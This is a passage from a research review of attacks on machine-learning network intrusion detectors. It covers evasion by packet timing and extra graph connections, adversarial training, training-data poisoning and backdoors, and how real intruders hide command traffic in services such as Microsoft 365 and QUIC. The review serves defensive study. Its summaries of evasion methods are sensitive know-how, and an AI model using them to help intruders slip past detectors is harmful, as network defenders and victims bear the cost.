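| Features changed | 42 of 82 | all 30, including flow ID, ports and timestamp | 23 of 29 |
| Choice of changes | queries, tree thresholds, exact solver | gradients of a neural network | one fixed direction |
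| Result | nearly all attack flows still detected | accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% | recall fell from 99.9% to 45% |

Raj and colleagues blame the sharp thresholds in decision trees, which a tiny change can cross. But Zaro's trees have them too, so thresholds alone cannot explain the difference. The features are a more likely reason, since they include the timestamp, one of the shortcuts described earlier. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would shift each flow by about 14 minutes, possibly out of the period in which the attack took place. The forest would then fail because it had learned when the attack took place, and the result would be little evidence about a forest trained without timestamps.

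A carefully aimed attack also seems unlikely to have caused the collapse. Raj and colleagues calculated the changes using a neural network, yet that network kept 95.5% accuracy while the forest did far worse. They altered benign flows as well as attacks, and counted mistaking one type of attack for another as an error. They acknowledge that their altered records would correspond to broken packets.

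The gap between Zaro's results and those of Atif and Ali probably has a different cause, since both studies tested XGBoost without timestamps or ports. Moving 20% of the way to an average can greatly change a small flow. If an attack flow has 100 bytes and the benign average is 10,000, the altered flow has 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,080 bytes, about 21 times the original. Atif and Ali also changed features that depend on the victim's replies, and they had removed TCP window sizes and the server's TCP flags from the data. Zaro's trees could still use those features, and his attacker could not change them. He suggests this as a reason the trees were robust but has not tested it.

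If he is right, the robustness may not be entirely real, because an attacker could change the initial TCP window by using a different computer. Features that an attacker cannot alter in a test may still be shortcuts.

Results for neural networks are no more consistent. Zaro's 1D-CNN withstood moderate changes but failed under the largest changes allowed. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that adding layers could make detectors easier to evade on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, although it made no significant difference in an image-recognition task.

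### Adversarial training and its cost on ordinary traffic

The most common defence is adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered examples correctly. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

min over *w* of E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*, *w*)]

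The inner part finds the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the model's weights *w* to reduce the average loss, E, over these worst cases. In practice, the training program alternates between the two, typically using FGSM or PGD to find the changes. This slows training, and it trains the model only against the kinds of change that the program generates.

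Training a model to flag altered attacks can also make it worse on ordinary traffic. If a password-guessing flow and a backup program's failed logins have similar features, a model taught to flag every small variation of the attack may flag the backup program too. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), which concerns networks inside vehicles, describes this as a trade-off between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on altered data.

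The amount by which hardening reduces performance on ordinary data varies widely. In *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025), a hardened detector had an accuracy of 95.3% on ordinary data and 94.5% on data altered with FGSM. Nasir and colleagues' detector reached 95.0% on ordinary data from UNSW-NB15. Measuring the reduction requires comparing each score with that of the same model without hardening, and these scores do not separate false alerts from missed attacks.

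*Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) tested adversarial training on several neural detectors and reported a much larger loss. One detector fell to about 52% accuracy even when only 5% of the retraining samples were altered.

elShehaby and Matrawy found that regular retraining on recent data, without any altered examples, can also weaken gradient-based attacks. The attacker calculates changes for one version of the model, and the operator has replaced it by the time they are used. This costs less accuracy on ordinary traffic than a badly chosen hardening method might, but it requires a steady supply of correctly labelled flows, and it gives an attacker repeated chances to influence the training data.

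## Attack experiments on traffic, connection graphs and training data

Problem-space attacks change packets or connections instead of flow records. Poisoning attacks corrupt a detector's training data.

### What makes an evasion test realistic

Under Pierazzi and colleagues' constraints, the attacker must be able to send the altered packets, and the attack must still work. The detector must also compute its own features from those packets, so that the test includes any side effects of the changes.

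According to *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024), problem-space attacks usually begin in feature space. The attacker's software searches for feature values that would evade the model, then for packets that would produce those values.

### Han and colleagues' attack on Kitsune

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked Kitsune, the packet-by-packet anomaly detector, without access to its model or output. Their attacker could delay the attack's own packets and insert extra ones that the victim would ignore, but could not delete or reorder packets. Under the looser of two limits, the altered attack could contain up to 50% extra packets and take up to five times as long.

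A neural network first proposed feature values that were close to the attack's own but likely to pass as benign. A search program then tried many combinations of delays and extra packets, and kept the one whose features came closest to the proposal. The table gives the share of previously flagged attack packets that Kitsune no longer flagged:

| Attack | Attacker knows the features | Attacker guesses the features |
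|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Denial-of-service flood | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| DDoS | 55.9% | 33.1% |

The DDoS attack was the hardest to hide because its anomaly scores started far above the threshold. The changes lowered the scores by more than 99.99% on average, but Kitsune still flagged 44% of the packets.

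Spreading the Mirai packets out at random, a much cruder method, also worked fairly well, hiding 63% of them. This fits the earlier finding that Kitsune's success on this recording depended largely on packet counts. The near-total evasion with Mirai is therefore partly due to the test being unusually simple.

The attack was less effective against detectors that used flow features from CICFlowMeter, hiding between 31% and 85% of the Mirai traffic and between 26% and 50% of the DDoS traffic, depending on the model. Han and colleagues conclude that flow features are slightly more robust than Kitsune's. But several of the flow-based detectors were also less accurate before the attack, so an operator would not necessarily benefit from switching to them.

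Han and colleagues replayed the altered attacks on virtual test networks to check that they still worked. The Mirai scan found the same eight devices, and every attack achieved its original effect. But the floods became weaker, because delays reduce the traffic per second. A flood that takes five times as long has a fifth of the average rate, so part of the evasion came from attacking less forcefully.

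To defend Kitsune, Han and colleagues measured how far the attack moved each feature towards benign values, then removed the 20% of features that moved most easily. This reduced evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed F1 by no more than 5%. Adversarial training helped less and gave inconsistent results. However, they chose which features to remove using the same attack that they used to test the defence, and they do not describe an attacker who retunes the attack to the remaining features.

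### Changing traffic while sending it

*TANTRA* (2021) criticizes Han and colleagues' method because an attacker who prepares all the packets in advance cannot react to the victim's replies or to network delays. It proposes an attack that changes only the packets' timing. Ennaji and colleagues report that this attack evaded three anomaly detectors 99.99% of the time on average, but needed a recording of benign traffic from the target network.

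*Sneaking Through Security* (2022) goes further by changing live traffic. According to Ennaji and colleagues, its software predicts how the features of the current flow will develop and chooses a change for each outgoing packet. Its evasion rate was at least 64.2% against most of the classifiers tested.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, assume an inline detector that drops malicious traffic, so the attacker learns only whether a flow got through. The attacker sends harmless test flows with the sizes and timing of the planned attack and checks whether replies arrive. A model pre-trained on public benign traffic generates ordinary-looking sizes and delays, and a second model learns from the feedback where to use them. In tests covering 80 scenarios and six detectors, including some with built-in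 resistance to evasion, the attack succeeded more than 96.65% of the time with at most ten modification steps.

This result does not apply to passive sensors, which give an outsider no such feedback. A network that blocks a sender's address after an alert, as the supercomputing centre's router did, would also interrupt the testing. Liu and colleagues expect many operators to avoid such blocking because one address can serve many legitimate users. The detectors they targeted ignore payloads, so a signature rule on the same link might still catch an unencrypted attack.

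Altering traffic one packet at a time is much harder for an attacker than planning changes to a whole flow. *NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measured this on classifiers that censors use to block particular applications, not on intrusion detectors. These classifiers judge a connection by at most its first 30 packets, and the attacker has to make a blocked application look like a specific permitted one. When the attacker's software had the whole opening sequence in advance, it succeeded in 82.0% of cases on one dataset and 81.8% on another. When it had to commit to each change before the next packet arrived, success fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Intrusion detectors may be easier to fool, because an attack can resemble any kind of benign traffic, but tests that plan with the complete flow probably still overstate what an attacker could do on live traffic.

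### Timing as a weak point

Attackers control when they send packets, and many detectors depend on timing. Ennaji and colleagues attacked detectors that compute features over fixed two-second windows by shifting some packets across the boundary between two windows. This changes the features of both windows but not the contents of the packets. They recomputed the features from recorded packets after each shift.

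The effect varied greatly with the attack. On one dataset, a neural network missed 96% of the slow DDoS windows it had previously detected. On another, all three models still caught nearly all the DDoS, scanning and password attacks. Some of the evasion came from windows that the shifts had emptied of packets, so the detector had nothing to classify.

Larger shifts were easier to detect. For one type of attack, 84% of the altered traffic passed four additional timing checks when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% passed when the limit was one second.

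In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) found a similar weakness in a detector of stepping stones, which are compromised machines through which an intruder relays a connection. The detector matches incoming flows with outgoing ones, and for several protocols it recognised over 99% of relayed connections at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Padding the packets hardly affected it, but even modest random delays made it much less accurate.

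### Detecting evasion of autoencoders

A developer can add a second detector that looks for signs of manipulation instead of making the original model more robust. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) built two such detectors against PANDA, an existing attack.

PANDA writes 235 packets as a grid of 235 by 235 bits, which an autoencoder can process like a black-and-white image. The attacker knows the type of model and its inputs, trains a surrogate and uses the fast gradient sign method to change only the bits that record gaps between packets. These changes tend to concentrate the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the timing columns. Bunzel and Siwakoti's first detector therefore computes

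*S* = error in the timing columns / total error

and flags a grid if *S* is at least 0.16. On traffic from cameras, *S* averaged about 0.04 before the attack and 0.32 after it. The second detector is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing bits of unaltered traffic.

| Detector | Altered windows caught | Unaltered windows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of error in timing columns | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 2 of 39,058 |
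| Autoencoder for timing | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) | 1 of 1,342 |

On one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered attempts to identify services. The unaltered windows also include ordinary attack traffic, so the last column does not give a false-positive rate for benign traffic.

More seriously, the evasion mostly disappeared when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back. Adjusting the packet timestamps to be whole microseconds and move forwards returned the anomaly scores almost to their original values. They tested the first detector only on grids in memory, not on packets. They tested the second on traffic read back from files, but the original autoencoder would probably have flagged most of that traffic anyway. Neither test shows that the defence stops an attack that works on a network.

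The attacker also does not know about the new detectors. Both examine only timing, so an attacker who knew about them could keep the timing normal and change other fields. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge this and leave tests against such an attacker to future work.

### Extra connections in a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a connection partly by the connections around it, so altering one connection's features changes only part of the model's input. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) found that GNN detectors resisted feature changes better than other models but were vulnerable to changes in the graph itself. An intruder can make such changes with ordinary traffic, for example by connecting a compromised machine to others.

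Galli and colleagues used these structural attacks on E-GraphSAGE. Their attacker controls a machine inside the network and knows that a GNN is in use, but does not know the model's details and cannot observe its decisions. They trained a separate model for each of five botnets in CTU-13 and each of eight attack types in ToN-IoT, with ten benign flows for every malicious one.

Adding harmless connections from compromised machines to random others usually reduced detection the most. For the Menti botnet, recall fell from 100% on the unaltered graph to an average of 2.7% when the attacker added up to 20 such connections. Adding malicious connections was less reliable, because a large number of them formed a pattern that the model could recognise. New hosts had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100.

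Galli and colleagues then hardened the models with adversarial training. They first trained each model on ordinary traffic, then added copies of benign flows reassigned to hosts with few connections. Average recall on the altered Menti graphs rose from 2.7% to 92.6%. The Rbot and Murlo botnets and ToN-IoT's DDoS and password attacks also became much harder to hide, but no hardened model detected everything.

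On unaltered graphs, average F1 rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT. These averages obscure drawbacks in detecting some attacks, such as the Virut botnet, where F1 stayed at 0.945 and recall rose, but precision fell from 97.9% to 94.7%. Given the size of the test set, that means about 340 false alerts instead of 130, or a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 0.2%. On a network where attacks are rare, the extra false alerts could outweigh the better recall.

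After the hardening, Galli and colleagues repeated the same three attacks without adapting them, and their training examples closely resemble the most damaging one. They also added the connections to recorded data instead of sending traffic. Their graphs treat each combination of address and port as a separate node, so real extra traffic from new ports might attach to a different node from the malicious flow and hide it less effectively.

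### REAL-IoT

Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025), in *REAL-IoT*, tested three GNN detectors on a combination of public datasets: E-GraphSAGE, Anomal-E and CAGN-GAT Fusion, a newer design that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They removed connections, injected hosts and, with full knowledge of the models, altered features with the gradient attack PGD. Each cell gives precision and then recall at the largest change tested:

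| Detector | Unaltered | Features altered (PGD) | Connections removed | Hosts injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | 94%, 83% | 65%, 91% | 94%, 83% | 80%, 84% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 95%, 74% | 74%, 54% | 95%, 74% | 79%, 71% |
| Anomal-E | 91%, 10% | 21%, 100% | 92%, 11% | 40%, 10% |

Injected hosts lowered precision but hardly changed recall, so they caused false alerts without hiding many attacks. In Galli and colleagues' tests, extra connections hid nearly all the Menti traffic. Their attack has a different aim, since it adds connections to the compromised machine itself, which can disguise its malicious flows.

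The altered features did more damage overall. This seems to contradict the claim that GNNs resist such changes, but Zhan and colleagues gave this attacker full knowledge of the model. Two of the three detectors also failed by flagging far too much traffic, and their recall rose. Anomal-E's recall was only 10% to begin with, so its stable recall in the other tests is not evidence of robustness.

Zhan and colleagues also recorded about an hour of real traffic from one attacking computer and four simulated smart devices, which produced 4,161 flows. Without further training, E-GraphSAGE had an F1 of 0.91 on this traffic and CAGN-GAT Fusion had 0.85. The attacks included a flood with false source addresses, which adds many apparent hosts to a graph, but Zhan and colleagues give no separate score for it. The results therefore mainly show whether the models work on a new network.

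They then asked language models to identify the victims of injected hosts so that the software could remove them from the graph. In a test with 100 original hosts and 20 injected ones, GPT-4o raised CAGN-GAT Fusion's F1 from 0.72 to 0.77, while DeepSeek R1 lowered it to 0.61 by wrongly flagging 40 hosts. The prompts also distinguished original connections from artificial ones, which an operator could not do, so even the improvements overstate how well the method would work in practice.

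### Attackers who respond to a defence

The evasion studies make different assumptions about the attacker, and few let the attacker respond to a defence:

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Traffic | Result | Attacker adapts to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | features known or guessed, no access to the model | recorded packets, altered and replayed | 33% to 99% of Kitsune's detections evaded | no retuning described |
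| Liu and colleagues | whether each flow passes | packets altered by a prototype | over 96.65% success | yes, learns from robust detectors' responses |
| Ennaji and colleagues | own traffic, approximate window length | recorded packets with shifted times | from almost no effect to 96% evasion | no |
| Bunzel and Siwakoti | model type and features | recorded traffic, mostly altered in memory | 99.7% and 98.6% of altered windows caught | no, unaware of the defence |
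| Galli and colleagues | that a GNN is in use | connections added to recorded flows | Menti recall 2.7%, then 92.6% after hardening | no |
| Zhan and colleagues | full for features, little for graph changes | simulated changes to public datasets | mostly more false alerts | no |
| Wu and colleagues | surrogate classifiers | recorded flows with padding and delays | 43.5% success after four rounds | yes |

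Real attackers can look for a new attack when a defence stops their first one, so Wu and colleagues ran four rounds in which they retrained both the classifier and the attack. After the last round, the attack still succeeded in 43.5% of cases, compared with 17.8% for the best competing method. It had averaged about 82% in the main tests, which did not include these rounds, so retraining helped the defender considerably but did not end the evasion. In these rounds the attacker had the complete opening sequence in advance, so a live attacker would probably do worse.

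Wu and colleagues also found that the classifier became much harder to evade when it observed more packets or stopped using features that the attacker could easily change. Han and colleagues' defence relies on the same idea. Its main drawback is that a feature an attacker can change may also be one of the most useful for detecting ordinary attacks.

### Poisoning detectors that keep learning

If a detector keeps updating what it treats as normal, an attacker can shift that standard gradually. Suppose the detector flags any machine that sends over 20% more data than the day before. A machine whose traffic grows by 15% a day never triggers an alert, although its volume doubles in five days.

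An attacker can also poison a supervised classifier by label flipping, which changes the labels of training examples but not their features. This usually lowers the model's scores, so staff may notice it.

Some detectors keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they reuse at each update to avoid forgetting earlier patterns. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a corrupted example in this buffer affects every later update. Retraining more often does not help, because each update reuses the same bad example.

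A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally on most traffic and gives the answer the attacker wants only when a flow contains a particular pattern. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in flow-based detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. In a dataset as large as the original CIC-IDS2017, that would be about 28 of 2.8 million flows. The backdoors had high success rates, but the models' scores on clean traffic stayed close to normal, so a standard test set would probably not reveal them.

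To find such backdoors, Spelter and colleagues make small, controlled changes to flows and look for features that seem to act as a trigger. They also compare the suspect model with a baseline produced by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

The 0.001% figure measures how much poisoned data is enough, not how hard it is to insert. An attacker must get chosen flows into the training set with suitable labels, which may be easy if the detector accepts all unflagged live traffic as benign and much harder if staff review the examples. Google's log-based system, for instance, retrains on analysts' decisions, so an attacker would first have to mislead an analyst.

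*WAPP* (2026) examines a related risk in web application firewalls that learn from live requests which inputs to allow. Malicious requests can get onto the list of permitted inputs, so *WAPP* filters out untrusted requests before deriving the rules. A strict filter may also exclude new legitimate programs, which are one of the main reasons to keep a detector up to date.

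## Reports of real intrusions

In experiments, researchers have evaded many learned detectors by changing an attack's timing or adding harmless connections. Security companies and government agencies publish accounts of how attackers try to avoid notice in real intrusions. Intruders often make their activity look like ordinary use by working with programs and online services that the victim's staff might use.

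A report of a real intrusion can show that a learned network detector failed only if the detector was running, received the relevant traffic and raised no useful alert. Blaming an evasion method also requires evidence that the detector would have caught the intrusion without it. To show that the detector succeeded, a report must establish that an alert from the learned model, rather than a rule or a tip, led staff to the intruder. Public information about KUKURAT and similar malware from 2026 is not enough to show either failure or success.

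### KUKURAT and artificial background activity

KUKURAT is a remote access trojan, malware that lets an intruder control a machine from elsewhere. *QUIC and Covert* (Fakterman, 2026), published by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes it as part of an espionage campaign against governments in Southeast Asia. The attackers sent commands over HTTP/3, the version of the web protocol that runs on QUIC.

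The KUKURAT malware was in government networks by March 2026. Wes (2026), in *Who Generated the Baseline Your Detector Trusts?*, used Unit 42's findings to examine its most unusual feature, the ability to generate ordinary-looking web requests, temporary files and operations on the Windows registry, a database of settings. Some of the registry operations imitate Chrome recovering from a crash. Only the web requests would reach a network sensor.

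The effect of added ordinary traffic would depend on what the detector measures. Suppose a detector flags any machine if more than 5% of its connections look unusual, and an infected machine makes 100 connections an hour, ten of them unusual. If the malware adds 400 ordinary web requests, the unusual share falls from 10% to 2% and the alert disappears. A detector that scores each connection separately would still give the ten connections the same scores. One that tracks each machine's total connections might raise a new alert, because the total has grown fivefold.

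Unit 42's evidence shows that KUKURAT has this capability, but not that the intruders used it, because it is off by default in the published code. Wes explains that to prove use, investigators would need the settings and activity records from a particular infected machine. He also found no public comparison that measured a loss of detection, and no evidence that the attackers had retrained a detector to accept their activity as normal, so KUKURAT is not a documented case of poisoning.

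The artificial activity could even help defenders. Chrome's crash recovery is routine when Chrome performs it, but suspicious when another program does. Software on the infected machine can record which program was responsible, but flow records don't include this information, so a network detector would need to get it from another source. Wes proposes measuring the effect directly by replaying one incident's records with different sources of background activity and checking whether the detector's result changes.

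### Commands through familiar services

Malware usually has to contact its operators for instructions, which gives a network detector a chance to find it. Several groups have disguised these connections.

Intruders can send commands to a backdoor (a program that gives them continuing access) through a service that the victim's staff already use. In *China-nexus UAT-11587 targets government and policy organizations across Asia with Antino backdoor*, Shen (2026) reported for Cisco's Talos research team that attackers had used a previously undocumented backdoor, Antino, against targets including organisations in Taiwan, India, the Philippines and Cambodia. According to eSecurity Planet's *China-Linked Hackers Use Antino Backdoor in Asia* (2026), the attackers sent Antino's commands through Microsoft 365 and compromised about 350 machines in eight countries.

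In an office that relies on Microsoft 365 for email and documents, nearly every computer contacts Microsoft all day. A graph-based detector would not flag one more connection to Microsoft as unusual, and an administrator could not block the service without stopping work. The timing of the connection might still be unusual, but email programs also check for new messages at regular intervals.

Intruders can also hide commands in traffic that a server normally receives. *North Korea-linked Hackers Hide a Backdoor Inside HAProxy* (Paganini, 2026) describes a backdoor inside a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among servers. The load balancer kept working normally while the backdoor masked its command traffic and stole data. Load balancers normally receive connections from unfamiliar outside addresses, so these connections would be weak evidence of an intruder.

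A second espionage campaign that used QUIC targeted Myanmar's government and diplomats. Hive Pro's *Operation QUICSILVER Drops a Go Backdoor on Myanmar Government* (2026) describes malware that sends encrypted commands over QUIC to evade conventional inspection. The malware also checks the server's identity against built-in data, so it would probably refuse a connection through a "break and inspect" device.

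Packet sizes and timing remain visible in QUIC traffic, so these cases could support using flow-based models. Testing that would require recordings of both the malware's traffic and ordinary traffic from the same networks, since many legitimate websites also use QUIC.

### Remote-support tools and stolen accounts

Some intruders need little or no malware of their own. The FBI's *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors' Deployment of Telegram C2*, which follows a notice from March 2026, describes Iranian government hackers who offered IT services to dissidents and journalists on social media. Victims who accepted the offer downloaded either AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-control program, or malware disguised as an installer for a program they used. The malware received commands through the messaging service Telegram.

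An AnyDesk session with an impostor produces much the same traffic as one with a real support technician. In both cases, the user's computer keeps an encrypted connection open, sends images of the screen and receives mouse movements and keystrokes. Packet sizes do not reveal who is at the other end or whether the user was deceived. A company that does not use AnyDesk could write a rule that flags it, but one that does would need to know which sessions its support staff had arranged.

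The FBI recommends using the signatures and other technical indicators in its notice to search for the malware. This may work well for samples investigators have already analysed, but it does not help identify misuse of AnyDesk itself. Many victims were private individuals, whose devices may never have been on a network with an intrusion detector.

Intruders in organisations combine legitimate software with hacking tools. In attacks on the energy and government sectors in Southeast Asia, Unit 42 found that the attackers often used common open-source tools, including the virtual private network program SoftEther VPN and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows machines. They had only recently added a backdoor of their own. A VPN lets an intruder carry out many activities through one encrypted connection, so a sensor at the edge of the network records a single long flow. A sensor inside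 the network could still record the intruder's connections from the infected machine to others.

Those internal connections often resemble administration because the tasks are similar. An administrator logs in to many servers, runs commands, copies large files and may work at night. An intruder with the administrator's password can do all of this over the same ports and with the same tools. A lateral-movement detector may flag logins from an unfamiliar computer, but that clue is absent if the intruder has taken over the administrator's own machine. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, all four successful attacks that the alerts missed involved a legitimate user's account.

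Intruders also interfere with evidence on the machines they attack. Antoniuk (2026), in *Hackers target government Windows systems in Asia with new malware*, describes NetamLoader, malware that can disrupt Windows security scans and delete system logs. Detectors that analyse logs could lose their input unless another machine has already stored a copy. The malware also communicates with the attackers' servers, and it cannot delete a separate sensor's flow records of those connections. A network detector is useful here even if it only directs an analyst to the right machine.

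### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Attackers can hide commands in Microsoft 365 without knowing anything about a detector's model. Much evasion research assumes a more sophisticated attacker, who uses the model's gradient or queries the model many times. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers usually choose simpler methods that take fewer resources. The team included researchers from Meta and Norton as well as universities.

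Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident that came from an attack using gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They found tricks that attackers had used for decades in a small subset of the rest.

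This sample is a reasonable place to look because an attacker who makes the smallest change needed to evade a model will often end up close to its decision threshold. But the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate, so it could miss the most successful evasions.

They also studied Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and combines learned models with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including repeated queries. Only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the response is delayed and reflects several layers, attackers may not know which model stopped them, or even that a model was involved. An attack that fools a neural network in a laboratory might never reach that network in practice.

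In a 2021 contest, teams tried to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers commonly use the number of queries to measure how demanding an attack is, but the hours of work may matter more to a criminal. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

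The evidence concerns phishing and spam, not network intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network detectors and cites obstacles described earlier, such as outsiders' lack of access to the model. It describes blind changes, made without knowledge of the model, as more practical. These are good reasons to expect simple evasion, but the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real cases are absent, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

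Public lists of attacks on machine learning can also make sophisticated evasion seem more common than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. It reports that some of the attacks would not achieve a real attacker's aims and some were non-malicious tests by academics.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, that real attackers don't compute gradients. An investigator who finds a successful evasion may have no way to tell whether the attacker calculated the changes or guessed them. Their argument also depends on how much effort attacks require, which can change. They quote the view that optimising an attack takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks. AI that writes software could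 reduce that engineering effort, although it would make simple methods easier too.

### Intrusions that involve AI

Attackers already use AI to write code. Porat and Fakterman (2026), in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure*, report custom malware, stolen credentials and web shells (programs planted on a web server to accept an intruder's commands). The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026), apparently about the same campaign, describes the scripts as AI-assisted. AI-assisted scripts are weaker evidence than "AI-powered" suggests, because a person can run an intrusion with scripts that a model wrote.

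The distinction matters for network detection because an AI agent that chooses and carries out the steps itself could change the traffic more than a model that only writes code. Flow records don't show who wrote a script, and a web shell produces the same requests whether a person or a model programmed it. An agent might try many machines at once, which would make a scan easier to notice, or wait weeks between connections. It could also write a different command for each target, which would weaken rules that match exact text but might leave the pattern of connections unchanged.

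Employees' coding agents, which also trigger alerts, make such activity harder to interpret. A detector trained before a company adopted these tools could flag both an intruder's agent and an employee's, while one retrained afterwards might treat both as normal.

The developer of an AI model may notice an attack in a customer's instructions to the model. This is evidence about the developer's monitoring, but it does not show whether a sensor on the victim's network raised an alert. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 tests of AI models on simulated networks also do not measure how well the models avoid detection, because the networks had no active defenders.

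### Which intrusions become public

Reports cover only intrusions that someone has found, and even those may have gone unnoticed for a long time. Securelist's *GoSerpent*, by researchers at the security company Kaspersky, describes malicious activity that they discovered in February 2026 and that had been going on since late 2025. The Iranian campaign that the FBI describes dates back to autumn 2023.

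Missing cases can distort the apparent mix of methods. Suppose 100 intruders enter similar networks, 40 with crude methods and 60 with quiet ones. If defenders find 75% of the crude intrusions (30) and 10% of the quiet ones (6), crude methods will account for 83% of known cases but only 40% of all intrusions. The same bias could affect the evidence that real attackers prefer simple methods, since well-optimised evasion should be harder to find.

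Victims do not report every intrusion they notice either. TibCERT, an emergency response team for the Tibetan community, counted 49 submitted incidents in one quarter and believes the true number is substantially higher (*His Holiness The Dalai Lama's 91st Birthday*, 2026). Investigators may also be unable to determine how far an intrusion spread. Kaspersky found NetamLoader on one computer, but Antoniuk notes that the number of affected systems remains unclear.

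Security companies then choose what to publish. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026) covers selected hacking groups and includes only part of the information that its paying customers receive. Companies may withhold details for good reasons, such as protecting victims or an ongoing investigation. But a company also gains more from describing an attack its product caught than one it missed, and reports often also serve as advertising. Unit 42, for example, tells readers that Palo Alto Networks' customers are better protected from the threats it describes.

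VPNCentral's *Palo Alto links CL-STA-1087 to long-running espionage campaign* describes intruders who had targeted military organisations in Southeast Asia since at least 2020 and sometimes kept their access for months. Palo Alto Networks says its Cortex security products helped uncover the campaign. This does not establish that a learned network detector succeeded, because Cortex covers individual machines as well as networks and uses both rules and learned models. It also does not show how many similar intrusions Cortex missed.

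A victim could provide better evidence by running a learned detector on traffic stored before the intrusion was discovered and checking when, if ever, it would have raised an alert. The test would also have to count the false alerts from the same period. For an intrusion that lasted months, the test requires flow records from the beginning, which many organisations may have deleted by the time they learn of the attack.
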